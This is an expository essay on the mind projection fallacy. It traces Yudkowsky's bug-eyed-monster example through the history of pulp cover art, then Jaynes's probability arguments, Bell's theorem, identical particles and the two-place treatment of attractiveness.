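# The Bug-Eyed Monster and the Woman: Yudkowsky's Example of the Mind Projection Fallacy

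## The magazine covers and what Yudkowsky made of them

The mind projection fallacy is the error of mistaking something in one's own mind, such as a response, an idea or a state of ignorance, for a property of the outside world. The physicist E. T. Jaynes named it, mainly with probability in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, later illustrated it with the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster (BEM to fans) carries off a woman in a torn dress.

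Yudkowsky is best known for warning that an AI more capable than people might pursue goals nobody wanted it to have. In 2006 he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, the affiliation given in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). Much of his work first appeared as blog posts, including a long argument about AI with the economist Robin Hanson, which they later collected as a book. He published the post about the monster on 11 March 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson also wrote. It later moved to LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, and into the Sequences, the collected edition of his essays. He had already used the image in a 2006 draft chapter on AI risk.

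### The argument of the post

The collected version, Read the Sequences' *Mind Projection Fallacy*, begins with an asymmetry. Alien invaders in early science fiction would sometimes seize a girl in a torn dress, for "intended ravishing", and yet they "never go after men in torn shirts". Yudkowsky then brings in biology. An alien without a human shape has its own evolutionary history, and so its own evolved psychology, and would be most unlikely to want a human woman. (Human tastes in bodies come from ancestors who had children with other humans. Nothing comparable stands behind a creature with tentacles.)

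Yudkowsky suggests that the artist probably never asked what the alien finds attractive. The artist found the woman sexy and took the sexiness to be a plain fact about her. Yudkowsky does not think the artist reasoned that all minds are wired much alike and that monsters must therefore like women. He treats the torn dress as a clue that the artist was thinking about the woman and not the alien, since mending it would make her less sexy to a human viewer whatever the alien's tastes.

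Yudkowsky describes the proposed mechanism in a programmer's notation. In many programming languages, "Woman.height" looks up the height stored in the record for the woman. He proposes that the brain stores attractiveness in the same way, as "Woman.sexiness", or does something metaphorically similar. Attractiveness depends on an admirer as well as the person admired, but such a record has no place for the admirer, so the answer is the same for a human or an alien. A person can therefore go from "she is attractive" to "the monster will be attracted to her" without reaching a step where they might doubt it.

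The essay ends with a joke that reverses the roles. In *Illegal Aliens*, a comic novel by Phil Foglio and Nick Pollotta, humans land on a planet of intelligent insects and see a film advertisement in which a human carries off a bug in a delicate chiffon dress. Human readers are not attracted to the bug, so they notice at once that the advertisement ignores what the human would want, a mistake the insects who made it presumably did not notice.

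Yudkowsky lists other cases of the same error, including Kant's claim that space is by its nature flat. When LessWrong readers went through the post again in *[SEQ RERUN] Mind Projection Fallacy*, one of them objected that Kant had done the reverse, since he held that space belongs to the mind's way of perceiving and that everybody else was mistaking it for a feature of the world. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't affect the monster example.

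More importantly for the monster example, Yudkowsky cites no experiment on how brains store attractiveness. He infers this from the mistake, and he infers the mistake from the covers, so it matters what publishers put on those covers and why.

### The covers and their buyers

The phrase began as a complaint. The earliest use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *bug-eyed monster* entry is a letter from a reader, Martin Alger, in the August 1939 issue of *Thrilling Wonder Stories*. Alger announced a mock society for the prevention of bug-eyed monsters on science-fiction covers, gave it an abbreviation fifteen letters long, and signed off with a plea for "more civilized covers". Not everyone wanted to join. In October a reader named Aylesworth wrote in to say of the monsters' eyes that "the farther out their orbs bulge, the better I like it". By late 1940 BEM stood on its own as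 a word. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *BEM* entry quotes Parmer Farrell, who teased the cover artist Earle Bergey because the monsters on his latest picture looked "extremely jovial" for creatures that the story's author had made so tough. (Bergey, at least on that occasion, does not seem to have given much thought to the aliens' state of mind.)

The phrase later became a put-down. Black Gate's *The Original Bug-Eyed Monster* (2014) describes how *Galaxy* and other more serious magazines of the 1950s drew new readers partly by making fun of early science fiction and its monsters. Much of what people think they remember about the covers may come from this mockery.

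The covers themselves were more varied. Two SF Encyclopedia entries disagree about which were archetypal. *Bug-Eyed Monsters* names Howard V. Brown's early work for *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, while *Monsters* names the May 1931 cover of *Astounding*. In *How bug-eyed was my monster*, the writer G. W. Thomas went through the magazine with the worst reputation, the *Astounding* that the Clayton chain published from January 1930 to March 1933. Six of its 34 issues had a bug-eyed monster on the cover. Spaceships and machinery were far more common, and gorillas appeared on three. Women were scarce too. The first issue's cover shows one in a fur dress, but she stands in the background looking surprised while the hero punches a giant beetle.

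Thomas dates the monster with the half-dressed woman mainly to a later period, and to Bergey's paintings for *Thrilling Wonder Stories*. The chronology supports him. Bergey painted his first cover for a magazine of this kind in August 1939, the month Alger's letter appeared, so fans were already tired of the monsters when the artist most associated with the women had barely started.

According to SF Encyclopedia's *Bergey, Earle K* entry, the publisher, Standard Magazines, brought in Bergey and a second artist, Rudolph Belarski, specifically to add overt sex appeal and attract young men browsing at newsstands. Bergey went on to paint 59 covers for *Thrilling Wonder Stories* and 58 for its sister magazine *Startling Stories*, many of them showing pin-up girls in danger. The publisher's owner, Ned Pines, had him do the same for paperbacks, including a 1950 reissue of a staid book about Helen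 of Troy, which had no alien in it. When competition and pressure from Congress made Pines change course, Bergey proved just as good at painting hardware. Peter Haining, quoted in askART's *Earle Kulp Bergey*, noticed that Bergey's women wore next to nothing whatever planet they were on and whatever was threatening them.

### What the alien wanted

This supports an objection that readers raised in the comments from the start. The first commenter said the picture reflects what the human reader finds sexy, not what the monster does. Another pointed out that nobody paints an alien carrying off a cow, because the audience would not worry much about the cow. On this view, the artist chose an attractive woman because she would sell the magazine, so we can't infer from that choice what the artist believed about aliens, just as we can't infer what an advertiser believes about cars from the handsome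 man in a car advertisement.

The pulp-art collector Robert Lesser, in a remark that Gizmodo reprinted, described the fantasy as one of rescue: a beautiful girl is in terrible trouble, you save her, and she is very grateful. The attacker in that story only needs to be dangerous. Publishers of horror magazines sold much the same scene with human villains. The painter didn't have to share the buyer's response, either. Illustration History's *Margaret Brundage* says that Brundage signed her work "M. Brundage" and that her scantily clad victims on the front of *Weird Tales* led many readers to assume the painter was a man. After complaints about the nudes, the editor tried a cover without any, but that drew complaints too, and the nudes were back within a month.

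People at the time understood the convention well enough to joke about it. In Fredric Brown's novel *What Mad Universe*, which *Startling Stories* ran in September 1948 with a cover by Bergey, a pulp editor lands in a universe where space girls really dress as they do on the covers. Lampkin (2010) reproduces the scene in *What's with those skimpy spacesuits*. The editor asks a woman why she wears the costume, and she asks him why a magazine would print such pictures if nobody wore such clothes. He has no answer, but the joke depends on readers knowing why magazines printed them.

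Yudkowsky's charge against the artists therefore looks weak. He and his critics agree that the artist probably gave no thought to the alien's desires. Yudkowsky treats this as a sign that the artist had a false belief about where sexiness resides. But the alien's desires had no bearing on Bergey's commission, and ignoring a question that doesn't matter to the job is not the same as getting it wrong.

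The aliens on the covers may also have motives other than lust. On the June 1939 cover of *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, as Thomas describes it, big-eyed aliens are filming human captives in a zoo. One commenter proposed that the aliens want food or slave labour and take whoever they can get, and that the artist chose to show an attractive captive. Another saw the monsters as stand-ins for men from an enemy tribe who kill and abduct, an old fear. That would explain why the monsters desire the women, but only because they represent human men, so the artist would have made no error about alien minds.

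Some covers illustrate a story that should settle what the captors want. Norman Saunders's cover for the first *Marvel Science Stories*, dated August 1938, illustrates Henry Kuttner's "Avengers of Space", whose heroine, Lorna Rand, repeatedly loses her clothes. *Space Opera From the Big Four*, an article on Thomas's website, summarizes the plot. Martian priests plan to sacrifice Lorna and the hero to Droom, a giant brain in a jar, which is the scene on the cover. Droom's beast-men chain her to a scorching metal ball in an arena for fun. On Saturn's moon Titan, a snake-headed chieftain who has lost the dinosaur that pulls his chariot harnesses the two humans in its place. Amoeba-like invaders are about to torture her for information when the hero steps in. In this summary, the captors want a sacrifice, entertainment, a draught animal and information, and they take men as well, while it is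 the hero who keeps noticing Lorna's body.

Yet Mike Ashley, a historian of these magazines, says that the same story contains aliens lusting after unclothed Earth women. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the summary omits the aliens' lust. Ashley also reports that the editor and publishers had asked Kuttner to spice up his submissions. In 1969, Isaac Asimov recalled a magazine of 1938 and 1939 that specialised in "the hot passion of alien monsters for Earthwomen". So lustful aliens did appear in print, though on a rather small scale. Yudkowsky's rule about men in torn shirts also has exceptions. In C. L. Moore's "Shambleau", which *Weird Tales* published in 1933, a Gorgon-like alien preys sexually on a man.

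Asimov had also made the biological point long before, in his March 1961 story "Playboy and the Slime God", a satire on a *Playboy* article about sex and aliens in the pulps. According to Asimov Wiki's *Playboy and the Slime God*, aliens who reproduce asexually abduct a man and a woman to study them, and can barely understand why there are two sexes.

The best defence of Yudkowsky's example is that the viewer commits the fallacy, even if the artist doesn't. A later commenter came close to this, saying that the fan who looks at the cover attributes his own wishes to the monster. The artist may have painted the scene only for money, but the example still works if people look at the picture, assume that the alien wants the woman for the reason a man might, and find nothing odd in that. Yudkowsky himself read that desire into the scene, as his phrase "intended ravishing" shows, although he went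 on to find it absurd. But one commenter reported never having thought that the alien took the woman for her looks, and told Yudkowsky that he was the one projecting.

Letters from the period do not settle the matter. William Hamling, later a magazine editor himself, begged *Marvel* to stop printing "such trash" after reading another of Kuttner's spicy stories. He was complaining about taste, and we cannot tell from his complaint whether he also found the aliens' lust biologically strange.

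The defence needs evidence about how viewers reach their conclusion, but the commenters had only their own impressions. Researchers could show people such a cover and ask what the alien wants and how surprising they find the answer. It would be better to vary the woman's looks and keep the rest of the scene the same, or to compare viewers who find her attractive with viewers who do not. Comparing a torn dress with a whole one would not be enough, because a torn dress might reasonably suggest something about the attacker's intentions. If Yudkowsky is right, viewers who are attracted to the woman should be quicker to assume the alien is too. A fair test would also leave out anyone who grew up reading these magazines, since they could expect the alien's lust from habit alone.

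## Jaynes's fallacy: mistaking what we know for how things are

Jaynes came to the idea of the fallacy through physics. He taught at Washington University in St. Louis and argued, often rudely, for the Bayesian view that a probability describes what a particular reasoner knows. *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes, 1990) traces the idea to his undergraduate days, when he learned how quantum theory treats particles of the same kind. The argument he was taught was roughly that because we can't tell the particles apart, they behave differently than they would if we could. To Jaynes this seemed to give people a magical power over matter. A few years later, at Berkeley, he heard J. Robert Oppenheimer make the same argument with complete conviction, and was too cowed to object.

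Other things bothered him in the same vague way. Statisticians talked about randomness and disorder as if these were properties like mass or length. He tried reading philosophy and found it worse. He began to think along new lines during a quiet year at St John's College, Cambridge, and in late 1987 he suddenly saw that everything that had troubled him for 40 years was the same error. He thought he had taken so long to see this because the error had no name.

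He presented the name at a Cambridge workshop in 1988, in a talk published as *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), and explained it more fully in the 1990 paper. The 1989 paper compares the mistake to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen. In the same way, people project their private thoughts onto the world and believe they see them there.

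The 1990 paper distinguishes two forms:

(A) My own imagination → a real property of nature

(B) My own ignorance → nature is indeterminate

Jaynes's first case of form A is the invention of gods. People who knew nothing of physical law, but knew their own wishes and intentions, asked who caused the weather when they should have asked what caused it. They imagined beings with minds like their own and the power to move things by will. So anthropomorphism, the expectation of humanlike minds where there are none, was part of the idea from the start, and Yudkowsky had to extend it only slightly to include the monsters on the magazine covers.

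Scientists also imagine things nobody has seen, and Jaynes did not object to that. He thought inventing the right hypothesis was the highest form of creativity. In his view, Darwin differed from the inventors of gods because a scientist treats the invention as a guess and is ready to drop it if it fails a test.

Form B came out of quantum theory, which in general gives only the probabilities of results. On the Copenhagen interpretation, associated with Niels Bohr, these probabilities are all there is to know, and Jaynes took its followers to mean that whatever the theory leaves open is open in nature too. He objected that no experiment could show that an event had no cause. The most it could show is that nobody had found one. For the same reason he thought there could be no test for randomness, any more than for ugliness or foolishness, which "exist only in the eye of the observer". (Ugliness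 is a passing comparison here, but it is very close to the example Yudkowsky later chose.)

### A coin and four cards

In *Probability is in the Mind*, the essay that follows the one about the monster, Yudkowsky explains Jaynes's view with a coin. Someone tells you the coin is biased, but not which way or how strongly. A frequentist, who takes a probability to be how often something happens in the long run, will say the probability of heads on the next toss could be anything except one half. Yudkowsky says it is one half, because you have no more reason to expect heads than tails.

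Suppose the coin lands on its favoured side four times in five, and you have no idea which side that is. Your probability for heads is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2, or 0.5. You toss it once and get heads. Now it is 80% likely that the coin favours heads, so your probability for heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Your information has changed, but the coin hasn't. Yudkowsky adds a robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics, which watches the start of the toss and predicts the result with 90% accuracy. He says there is no real probability of heads here. You and the robot assign different probabilities because you know different things.

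But this coin does have a property of its own, since it lands on one side four times in five. Jaynes agreed that a frequency is a property of the real world, which we measure. He used "probability" for something we assign to represent what we know. Bayesians and frequentists therefore expect the same results from a thousand tosses, and much of their disagreement is over which quantity to call "probability". The frequentist commits a fallacy only by supposing that a single toss has a probability regardless of what anyone knows.

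Yudkowsky's card puzzle is harder to dismiss as a dispute over what a word means. He has four cards, the aces and twos of spades and hearts, and draws two at random. The six possible hands are equally likely.

| Hand | At least one ace? | Ace of spades? |
|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades, ace of hearts | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of spades, two of spades | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of spades, two of hearts | Yes | Yes |
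| Ace of hearts, two of spades | Yes | No |
| Ace of hearts, two of hearts | Yes | No |
| Two of spades, two of hearts | No | No |

You ask whether he has at least one ace, and he says yes. That leaves five hands, and one of them is a pair of aces, so the probability of a pair is 1/5. If you had asked instead whether he has the ace of spades, and he had said yes, that would leave three hands, one of them the pair, so the probability would be 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if you had asked about the ace of hearts and he had said yes.

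The chance that he has both aces is 1/5 if he has at least one ace. This looks impossible, because that ace must be the ace of spades or the ace of hearts, and either one gives 1/3. But the two cases overlap. Three hands have the ace of spades and three have the ace of hearts, and the pair of aces belongs to both groups, so only five hands have an ace. Learning that he has the ace of spades leaves the pair and two other hands, while learning only that he has an ace leaves the pair and four others.

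The probability also depends on how you get the information, even when the player has the same hand and says the same words. Suppose you ask nothing, and a player who has an ace names one, choosing at random when holding both. Then "I have the ace of spades" gives you only a 1/5 probability of a pair, because a player with both aces would name the other one half the time.

So the probability can't belong to the cards, but that doesn't mean it belongs to a mind. A frequentist can deal these cards ten thousand times and will find a pair in about a fifth of the hands that have an ace and about a third of the hands that have the ace of spades. The puzzle is a problem for anyone who thinks a particular hand has its own probability, which a careful frequentist doesn't.

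### Clicks on a counter

Jaynes's main example in the 1990 paper is about causes. Learning one thing can change the probability of another even when the first has no influence on the second, though it is easy to assume that it must. Jaynes used events that happen at random times but at a steady average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a weak source.

Suppose you run the counter for three minutes and want to know how many clicks came in the first minute. If you know only that the average rate is ten a minute, you should expect about ten. Then someone tells you that there were just three clicks in all. Each click is equally likely to have come in any of the three minutes, so each has a one-in-three chance of having come in the first. The probabilities of none, one, two or three clicks in the first minute are 8/27, 12/27, 6/27 and 1/27. You should now expect one click, whether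 the average rate is ten a minute or one an hour.

In general, if you know that n₂ events happened in a time t₂, the number n₁ that happened in the first part, t₁, follows the binomial distribution:

P(n₁ | n₂) = [n₂! / (n₁! (n₂ − n₁)!)] × (t₁/t₂)^n₁ × (1 − t₁/t₂)^(n₂ − n₁)

The rate cancels out of the formula, as the case of one click in the first minute shows. If the rate is r clicks a minute, the probability of one click in the first minute is r·e^(−r). The probability of two in the next two minutes is (2r)²·e^(−2r)/2, and the probability of three in all three minutes is (3r)³·e^(−3r)/6. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels r³·e^(−3r) and leaves 2/4.5, which is 12/27.

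The rate stands for whatever makes the counter click. The total can't have caused the clicks in the first minute, because it didn't exist until two minutes later. But you need the total to estimate how many clicks came in that minute, and once you have it, the rate doesn't help. If you are predicting later clicks and already know the rate, the count from the first minute adds no information. Jaynes concluded that physical dependence and logical dependence are very different things. In his everyday example, he infers clouds from the sound of rain on the window, although the sound doesn't produce clouds.

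Non-Bayesians can accept this calculation because it uses only the standard rules of probability. A statistician who thinks of the rate as a physical fact about the source will get the same formula. The calculation shows that conditional probabilities don't always measure physical influence. Jaynes believed that a famous argument in physics depended on assuming they do.

### The charge against Bell

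In 1964 the physicist John Bell published a theorem about pairs of particles that fly apart from a common source. Two experimenters, far from each other, each choose a direction and measure the spin of their particle along it. The result is either up or down. Quantum theory predicts that, for the pairs Bell considered, experimenters who choose the same direction will always get opposite results.

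That alone is not very mysterious. Potvin, in *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem*, compares it to a pair of gloves in two boxes. If you open your box and find the left glove, you know at once that the other box has the right one, without anything having to travel between them. Albert Einstein thought the particles, like the gloves, must carry definite facts, which quantum theory leaves out.

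Bell worked out what follows if that is so. Write λ for all the hidden facts about a pair, a and b for the directions the experimenters choose, and A and B for their results. If nothing passes between the two sides, the chance of A should depend only on a and λ, and the chance of B only on b and λ:

P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ)

This limits how strongly the results can be correlated. *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (Gill, Helland and Jongejan, 2026) gives a short proof for the case where each side has two possible directions. Each result is scored as +1 or −1. X₁ and X₂ are the results one side would get for its two directions, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the results for the other side. In the expression X₁(Y₁ − Y₂) − X₂(Y₁ + Y₂), Y₁ and Y₂ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every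 pair, and its average can't be more than 2. Quantum theory allows an average of 2√2, about 2.83. Gill's *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position* cites a 1998 experiment by Weihs and colleagues that gave 2.73 with about 15,000 pairs. Later experiments closed the remaining loopholes and still exceeded 2.

Jaynes accepted the results and attacked the reasoning. The rules of probability, he pointed out, give a longer formula:

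P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | B, a, b, λ) × P(B | a, b, λ)

Bell had left B and b out of the probability of A because the far side can't influence the near one. Jaynes saw this as the old confusion of logic with physics. He illustrated it with an urn containing one red ball and one white ball. If you draw both without looking and then learn that the second was red, you can be certain that the first was white, although the second draw didn't affect the first. In the same way, he argued, only an inference travels faster than light between the two experimenters.

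Potvin replies that Jaynes's formula is true but too general, since it makes no physical assumptions. Bell was describing a possible physical world and working out what experimenters would see in it. The rules of probability always let you write the chance of a given throw of three dice as a product in which each die may depend on the others. If you know that someone shook the dice well, you can drop the dependence, which gives a shorter formula that is a special case of the first.

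Gill makes the point with pairs of dice. Half the pairs have only ones, twos and threes on their faces, and the other half only fours, fives and sixes. You send one die of each pair to Amsterdam and the other to Baghdad, and people there throw them. If you see a high number in Amsterdam, you can expect a high number in Baghdad. But if you already know which type of pair it is, seeing the Amsterdam throw doesn't help you predict the Baghdad one. Bell's λ corresponds to the type. It includes everything the particles have in common, so if neither side influences the other, then once you know λ, the result on one side shouldn't help you predict the result on the other.

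Jaynes's own urn fits Bell's formula. If λ is the order in which the balls will come out, then once you know λ, learning the result of the second draw tells you nothing more about the first. Jaynes himself used a step of this kind a year later, when he began a calculation about random events by assuming that, once you know the rate, what happens in one period is irrelevant to any other. Gill suspects that Jaynes never tried to follow Bell, and "completely missed the point", because he was so sure that paradoxes of probability come from muddled thinking.

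Jaynes's second complaint was that Bell had not allowed for hidden facts that change with time. At the 1988 workshop he heard the physicist Steve Gull argue that no pair of separate computers could reproduce the quantum results. Jaynes took this seriously and asked for a year to look for a hidden assumption in the argument. (Gill misreads him as expecting to need 30 years.) Gill's later paper, *Gull's theorem revisited* (2020), filled a gap in Gull's proof and confirmed the result.

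Gill's earlier paper already rules out changes over time as an explanation. It lets the computers store anything, exchange anything between rounds and even rewrite their own programs, so long as neither learns the other's setting during a round. Over 15,000 rounds, their chance of matching the quantum prediction is still less than 1 in 10³². Russell O'Connor, who says he is a big fan of Jaynes, accepts this in *Clearing Up "Clearing Up Mysteries"* (2015). He defends Jaynes on a smaller point, that Bell's theorem does not by itself prove that anything acts at a distance. Gill agrees, and says Bell did too.

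This also weakens the charge that belief in an indeterminate nature is just ignorance projected outwards. Jaynes was right that no experiment can show that an event had no cause. But these experiments do rule out the kind of cause he hoped for, one that acts only locally and has nothing to do with how the experimenters choose their directions. Other kinds of hidden cause remain possible. In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions, a measurement on one side instantly affects the other. Physicists still disagree about which assumption to give up. Gill, Helland and Jongejan accept the same proof and the same data, yet Gill holds that quantum probability is physical and doesn't come from a lack of information, while Helland ties the theory to what observers can know. Gill may be wrong, but Jaynes's diagnosis doesn't address his reasons.

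### Identical particles

Jaynes's scorn for the argument that annoyed him as a student is fair if a physicist really reasons that particles behave oddly because you and I can't tell them apart. But there is better evidence that particles of the same kind are exactly alike.

Some of it comes from counting. Two particles in two boxes can both be in the left box, both in the right, or one in each. In classical physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* explains, the last arrangement has twice the weight of either of the others, since there are two ways to get it. In quantum theory, all three arrangements have equal weight for photons, the particles of light, and two electrons can never share the same state. These differences show up in measured frequencies. Jaynes regarded such frequencies as properties of the real world, and he mocked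 the argument without denying the measurements.

Yudkowsky took up the question in a 2008 post, *Can You Prove Two Particles Are Identical?*. A philosopher in the post says that nobody can know that two electrons are exactly alike, because tomorrow's experiment might reveal a difference. On this view, physicists may file all electrons in "the same mental bucket", but that doesn't make the electrons the same. The philosopher is in effect accusing physicists of mind projection, a fallacy Yudkowsky had been warning his readers against only weeks before. Yudkowsky rejects the accusation because quantum theory predicts one result for particles that are exactly alike and another for particles that differ, so an experiment can settle the question.

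The simplest case uses two photons and a half-silvered mirror, which lets half the light through and reflects the rest. The photons reach the mirror at the same moment from opposite sides. They leave in different directions if both go through or both bounce off. Quantum theory gives each of these two possibilities an amplitude, a number that can be negative and whose square is a probability. Here the amplitudes are ½ and −½. If the photons are exactly alike, both possibilities lead to the same final state, so you add the amplitudes before squaring and get zero, which means the photons always leave together. If the photons differ, say in polarization, the final states are different, so you square before adding and get ¼ + ¼, which means they should leave in different directions half the time.

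Hong, Ou and Mandel did this experiment in 1987, the year of Jaynes's insight, and found that matching photons almost always leave together. The result doesn't depend on what anyone knows about the photons. If their polarizations differ, the effect disappears even when nobody checks the polarization. The philosopher can still insist that the photons carry some tag that never affects any experiment, but then the philosopher is the one asserting an imagined property without evidence.

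With both Bell's theorem and identical particles, Jaynes noticed a bad argument for a conclusion but overlooked a good argument for the same conclusion. Calling a property a projection is also a claim about the world, because it implies that the property would not exist without the observer, and that claim needs its own evidence. One way to test it is to keep the object the same and change the observer. The probability of heads changes when the robot watches the coin in your place, but the number of photons stays the same when somebody else counts them.

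## Why "attractive" needs an admirer

The same test works on the woman on the magazine cover. Her height is the same whether a man or a monster looks at her, but there is little reason to think the monster will find her attractive. Yudkowsky returned to the covers in a June 2008 post to explain how somebody could expect it to. In the version collected on Read the Sequences, *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, he calls the artist Fred and has him defend the picture. Fred thinks the monster will naturally prefer women to its own kind. "It may be an alien, but it's not stupid," he says, and it can see that women have soft skin instead of slimy scales.

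Fred's argument has three premises:

1. The woman is attractive.
2. Anyone who sees an attractive woman clearly will want her.
3. The monster sees her clearly.

It follows that the monster will want her, provided "attractive" means the same thing each time. But it is hard to find a meaning that makes all the premises true. If "attractive" means attractive to men, the woman is attractive, but a monster could see that and not want her. If it means attractive to every creature with good eyesight, the monster would want her, but Fred has no evidence that she is attractive in that sense, because he only knows how humans respond.

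Fred's speech is hard to reconcile with the first post, in which Yudkowsky thought the artist had probably never asked what the alien finds attractive, because Fred has asked and has an answer. In the comments on *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, one reader doubted that any artist ever said such a thing. Another defended the picture as an illustration of how evaluations can differ, whatever the artists really thought. By the end of the post, Fred has stopped arguing and his brain supplies the answer by instinct, so the speech is best read as that instinct put into words.

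### A function with a missing input

Yudkowsky's diagnosis uses the idea of a function, a rule that turns inputs into an output. Attractiveness, as he sets it out, needs two inputs, an admirer and an entity, and gives a score of zero or more:

Sexiness: Admirer, Entity → [0, ∞)

Fred treats it as if it needed only one:

Sexiness: Entity → [0, ∞)

He therefore expects the monster to arrive at the same score as he does.

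Yudkowsky thinks we can equally well say that attractiveness needs only one input, but that each admirer uses a different function. He labels Fred's function Sexiness_20934. The monster, Bloogah, uses Sexiness_72546.

| Function | Woman's score | Slime mold's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fred's (Sexiness_20934) | 5 | Not given |
| Bloogah's (Sexiness_72546) | 0.01 | 3 |

Bloogah's score for the slime mold is 300 times its score for the woman. You can't tell from these numbers whether Fred likes the woman more than Bloogah likes the slime mold, because the two functions have different units.

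Currying connects the two descriptions. Addition takes two numbers, but if you supply only a 2, you get a new function that adds 2 to any number. In the same way, if you supply Sexiness with only Fred, you get Sexiness_20934, and if you then supply the woman, you get 5. Some programmers call this partial application and use "currying" only for rewriting a function so that it takes its arguments one at a time.

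Once you specify the admirer, the score is a fact about the woman. You could write out Sexiness_20934 as rules about curves, skin, clothing and signs of status, without mentioning Fred. Anyone with the rules, including Bloogah, could work out that she scores 5, though Bloogah would have no reason to care. It is a fact about Fred that he uses these rules to decide whom to flirt with. If his taste changes, she will still score 5 on Sexiness_20934, but Fred will be using a different function.

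On this account, Fred's brain correctly works out how attractive the woman is to Fred, but mislabels the result "Woman.sexiness". Similarly, the probability of a pair of aces in the card puzzle depends on what you know, but everybody can agree that it is 1/5 for someone who knows only that the hand has at least one ace.

English makes it easy to leave out the admirer, since "she is attractive" is a complete sentence. One reader of the post pointed out that in Lojban, an invented language, the words for "amusing" and "beautiful" each have a place for the person who finds something amusing or beautiful. Leaving out the admirer usually does little harm because human admirers have a lot in common, but it causes trouble when the admirer is an alien. Yudkowsky readily agreed about the similarity among humans when a reader raised it.

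Writing attractiveness with two inputs doesn't prove that it needs two. You could also write height as a function of an observer and a woman, and it would give the same answer for every observer. Fred might believe that attractiveness is like this, and that anyone who gets a different answer is mistaken. A LessWrong reader raised a similar objection to telling people who look for the "ultimate purpose" of life that they forgot to say whose purpose they mean. They often reply that they don't mean anyone's in particular, so they haven't just forgotten an input. The case against Fred therefore rests on the biology in Yudkowsky's first post, which gives good reason to expect the monster's answer to differ.

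### Three errors in one picture

A viewer who thinks the monster wants the woman may have left out the admirer, which is projection. Or the viewer may have remembered that the monster is the admirer but assumed it shares the viewer's own taste, which is the typical mind fallacy. Or the viewer may have given it a human mind because people tend to imagine minds that way, which is anthropomorphism. All three errors lead to the same answer, so we can't tell from the covers which one the viewer made.

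John_O, a reader who commented on the first post in 2008, pointed out that correcting one of these errors might not correct another. Fred may accept that sexiness comes from his own mind, decide that the monster's mind works the same way, and still expect it to want the woman. John_O added that a property can be real without an alien noticing it. Another reader imagined people painting themselves as camouflage against aliens that see ultraviolet. The paint really would match the leaves in the colours humans see, but the aliens might still spot them at once.

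Someone can leave the admirer out of "attractive" without expecting others to agree. A music lover, for example, may believe that a symphony is beautiful in itself and that most people are too dull to hear it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described this habit in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757): "We are apt to call barbarous whatever departs widely from our own taste". An artist with this attitude would think the monster had terrible taste and wouldn't expect it to carry off a woman. So projection alone doesn't produce the magazine cover, because Fred also has to believe that the monster is a good judge.

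The typical mind fallacy can occur without projection. In *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader remembered thinking that everybody had the same favourite colour, purple, but saw colours differently. On this view, someone whose favourite was red saw red things the way the reader saw purple ones. The reader understood that colour might depend on the person looking, but still assumed that everyone shared the same preference.

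A person who has never been attracted to women might still expect the monster to want one, because men in stories usually do. This person remembers that attractiveness depends on the admirer and isn't relying on their own taste, but assumes the monster has the desires of a human man.

A theology professor whom one LessWrong reader remembered may be a better real example of leaving out the admirer than the covers are. The professor wondered whether evolution had made babies cute, but never considered that it might have made adults find babies cute. Other readers pointed out that it may have done both, since once adults favour certain features, babies who have more of them may get better care. The excuse that Bergey's covers were meant to sell magazines doesn't apply to the professor.

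### Weight, roads and a dress

In the Read the Sequences version of the first post, Yudkowsky contrasts sexiness with height and weight, which he treats as plain attributes of the woman. Weight is an awkward example because it also needs a second input, the place where she is standing. She would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon. Someone who forgets this makes the same logical mistake as Fred, but without projecting anything from their own mind.

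Height is a better candidate for a property of the woman herself. One reader asked whether even height makes sense to an alien that can't see. But a blind alien might measure the woman and a door with its tentacles. If it measured properly, it would agree with you about which was taller. Even if it couldn't measure her at all, her height would be the same.

Yudkowsky also compares Fred to someone trying to work out whether a building is intrinsically on the left or the right side of the road. The answer depends on the direction of travel. But that direction doesn't have to involve a mind, since a driverless car has a left side too.

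In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the missing input is a world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid people call "water" is a different substance, XYZ, and asked whether the word means the same thing there while nobody on either planet can tell the liquids apart. Yudkowsky answers that it depends on whether you have already filled in the world. If "water" means whatever the clear liquid turns out to be in a given world, the word means the same on both planets and XYZ is water on Twin Earth. If you have already filled in our Earth, "water" means H₂O, and Twin Earth has none. One reader complained that this only restates Putnam's question, but it does at least clarify what the two sides disagree about.

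Yudkowsky calls the error of dropping an input both the "Variable Question Fallacy" and the mind projection fallacy. Only the first name fits all these cases, because the missing input isn't always somebody's mind.

Colour is harder to classify. In 2015, people across the internet argued about a photograph of a dress, which looked white and gold to some and blue and black to others. A LessWrong reader reported that their office had split fairly evenly, and that nobody seemed to be joking. One person there saw white and gold on a computer screen, but blue and black when viewing the same screen through a phone that dimmed it.

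One reader called this a good example of mind projection. The dress reflects certain wavelengths, and the colour you see depends on those wavelengths, the lighting, the surroundings and you. On this view there is no further "true color" to argue about. Another reader replied that there was, and that they owned a device to measure it. They defined true colour as the light's brightness and mix of frequencies, and compared it to the acidity of wine, which winemakers measure with a pH meter even though drinkers disagree about how tart a wine is. Clothing catalogue photographers also have to get colours right, or customers will return the clothes.

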